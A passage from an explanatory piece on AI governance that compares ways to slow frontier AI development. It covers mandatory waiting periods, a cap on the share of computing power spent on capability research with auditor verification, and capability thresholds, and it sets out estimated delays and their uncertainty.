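| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |

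These figures are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait are based on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In the two-clock example with safety work at six years and capabilities at five, a five-month delay would raise the chance that safety comes first from 40 to about 44 percent. Lifland still thinks the 14-day wait is useful as practice. A company that is used to waiting two weeks and knows how to enforce the wait could extend it quickly if a safeguard were late.

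A limit on computing power for capability research would also be easy to check and might buy more time. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their computing power, that auditors verify the figures, and that capability research get no more than a fixed share. It estimates that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by about a year. According to the summary in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer instead of just slowing them down.

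A cap treats careful and careless companies alike, but auditors can verify it with existing methods. A threshold gives companies the right incentive, but only if someone can measure whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Until those measurements improve, a plan could use a cap or a waiting period as the gate, and let a company move faster only after outside reviewers accept its safety case. Nobody has tried this combination, so the support for it is theoretical.
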